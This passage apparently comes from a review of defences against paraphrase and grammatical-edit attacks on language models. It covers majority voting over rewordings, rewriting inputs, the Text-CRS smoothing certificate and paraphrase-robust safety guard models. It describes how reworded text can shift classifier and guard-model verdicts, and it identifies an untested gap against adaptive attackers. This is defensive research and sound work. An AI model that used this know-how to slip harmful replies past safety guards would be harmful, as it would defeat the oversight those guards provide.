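Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, but a user can still ask the same question in several wordings and take the majority answer. Suppose a model answers each wording correctly with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of five answers are right is:

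0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 99.1%

Voting over several wordings of a question would be a very good defence if the errors were independent, but they rarely are. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly in every wording and 10 incorrectly in every wording, and has a 60% chance of being right on each wording of the other 10. Its average accuracy with one wording is 86%. Voting over five wordings raises its success rate on the uncertain questions to 68%, and its overall accuracy to 86.8%. If the chance on those questions were 40%, voting would lower overall accuracy from 84% to 83.2%.

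Voting across rewordings takes at least six calls per question instead of one. Five calls answer the question, and at least one writes the rewordings. For the 15,858 questions of MMLU, that makes at least 95,000 calls. Processing the wordings together saves only part of this. In an experiment with a robot-control model, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that four wordings run as one batch used 2.98 times the resources of a single query. The paper also explains that voting can disappoint because pooling answers removes random errors, but not necessarily the errors that occur when paraphrases systematically push the model the wrong way.

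Published results look more like the example with correlated errors. When Seleznyov and colleagues took majority votes over prompt formats, accuracy barely changed, rising from 62.4% to 62.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 74.1% to 74.2% for DeepSeek V3. Voting did make both models more predictable, as the spread between formats fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3.

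A close vote also suggests that someone should check the answer. *Ensemble based approach to quantifying uncertainty of LLM based classifications* (2025), which uses 15 rewordings, gives an example in which the vote returns A with eight answers, against four for B and three for C. The paper also warns that an automatic rewording may not preserve what the user meant.

### Rewriting the input first

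Another defence rewrites each text once before it reaches the model. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) ran the synonym attack TextFooler on a training set, then trained the language model T5 to turn every intermediate version back into the original and to leave unedited texts alone. On film reviews, the rewriter lowered accuracy on unedited text by 0.5%, compared with 2.5% for the best earlier defence, and it stopped more attacks. It also protected a news classifier without retraining.

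A general language model can do the rewriting without special training. In *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024), a BERT news classifier had an accuracy of 95.1% before an attack and 83.6% on attacked texts that a language model had rewritten, which is 11.5 points lower. Each text also needed a call to a model much larger than the classifier.

Neither result is much evidence about grammatical edits. T5 learned to repair odd word choices, and "The proposal was rejected by the committee on Monday" contains none. A defence against restructuring would need a rewriter N that puts sentences into a standard form, such as active voice with time phrases at the end. If N turns every version of a sentence into the same text, then N(x′) = N(x), so f(N(x′)) = f(N(x)) and no rewrite can change the answer. Removing all punctuation has this property for punctuation edits.

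To normalise voice, N would have to be a parser-based program or a language model, and both make mistakes. The fact-entry system described earlier converts passives to actives, but it can mistake "by Monday" for an agent. A short passive has no agent to use as the subject of an active sentence. N can make these mistakes on any input, including unedited ones. In the largest test of language models, grammatical edits lowered MMLU scores by an average of 1.64 points, so a rewriter that makes more than about two answers in a hundred wrong would do more harm than the edits.

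### A certificate for reordered words

The defences so far offer no guarantee that a different rewrite won't succeed. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, prove one for text classifiers, using a technique called *randomised smoothing*. For reordering, it works like this:

1. Divide the positions in the text at random into groups of λ words, and shuffle the words within each group.
2. Classify the shuffled copy, and repeat with many other random shuffles.
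3. Return the most common label.

If the most common label has a probability of at least p_A and the runner-up at most p_B, the answer can't change under any reordering whose size is at most:

R = λ(p_A − p_B)

The size of a reordering is the total number of places that all the words move. Changing "The committee rejected the proposal on Monday" to "On Monday the committee rejected the proposal" moves two words five places each and the other five words two places each, for a total of 20. With λ = 100, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the radius R is 90, which would cover four such moves in a long review. If the seven-word sentence were the whole input, without padding, λ could be at most 7, and the radius would be too small to certify even one such move.

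With the largest λ, the formula is more conservative than it needs to be. The program shuffles all the words together, so the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every starting order, apart from sampling error, including orders that reverse the meaning.

The loss of ordinary accuracy is small. On 500 film reviews, a smoothed BERT classified up to 92.4% correctly with a certificate, while an ordinary BERT scored 91.5% on the full test set. On news topics the figures were 95.6% and 93.7%. These percentages include certificates of any radius, and they fall as the required radius grows. Topic and sentiment depend little on word order, so the method would probably do badly on natural language inference, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. Certification also takes a great deal of computation, because it uses 100,000 shuffled copies of each text.

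The reordering certificate doesn't cover changing a sentence to the passive, which adds "was" and "by" and may change the form of the verb. Text-CRS has a separate certificate for insertions combined with reordering, but the inserted words must lie within a small distance in the model's word representations. At one radius, Zhang and colleagues estimate that BERT could withstand about 11% of insertions drawn from a word's 50 nearest neighbours. "Was" and "by" aren't guaranteed to fall within the required distance. Text-CRS also doesn't cover paraphrases of whole sentences.

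For short texts, a guarantee can require far fewer calls to the model. The committee sentence has six versions. If a program could produce all six from any one of them, the vote would always be over the same set. With a fixed rule for ties, the result couldn't depend on which version the attacker sent. This takes six calls instead of 100,000, but the number of versions multiplies with every sentence added. The program must also never miss a valid version or add an invalid one.

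### Attackers who know about the defence

Most of these tests involved no attacker. The studies of extra training examples, consistency training and prompt voting used rewordings chosen in advance, without searching for ones that would defeat the defence. Their results therefore show how models perform on average under ordinary variation, or on the worst rewording in a short fixed list.

Gupta and colleagues went further by giving five attack programs unlimited queries. But those programs swap words and characters, and none was designed to exploit the rewriter. The system in *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022) gave useful protection even against skilled people who could adapt to it. It undoes tricks such as invisible characters, which had cut a hate-speech classifier's accuracy to below 15%. The paper calls these attacks "syntactic", but they don't change the grammar.

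Of these defences, only Text-CRS holds against every attacker, even one who knows the model completely, as long as the edit stays within the certified radius. No one appears to have tested a defence against an attacker who knows about it and rewrites sentences in the passive or moves phrases.

### When stability hides a difference

A model can become stable by ignoring information it needs. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) observed this in guard models, which judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. The researchers trained six guard models to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score.

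The models changed their verdicts least often when the target was the paraphrases' average score. But this was partly because they rated nearly everything as safer, and their accuracy on a standard safety test fell. A more cautious target, which moves towards the less safe scores when a few paraphrases look unusually safe, led to more changed verdicts than the average did, but better accuracy. With the cautious target, the larger Llama Guard's average rate of changed verdicts still fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

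The improvement carried over only partly to new styles such as legal language and pirate talk. Changed verdicts fell from 58% to 37% among replies that the larger Llama Guard had confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6.5% to 10% among those it had confidently rated safe.

Training can in principle discourage this blindness by including texts that look alike but mean different things. CoIN, the other special method that Sadrieh and Štefánik tested, pulls the internal representations of equivalent prompts together and pushes those of similar-looking but different prompts apart. When the prompt came with its answer, CoIN separated the two kinds by 0.74 to 0.79 on their scale, compared with at most 0.063 for the other methods. With the prompt alone, which is all a model has when someone asks it a question, the advantage shrank to 0.03 or less on the Qwen models and disappeared on the Llama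 models.
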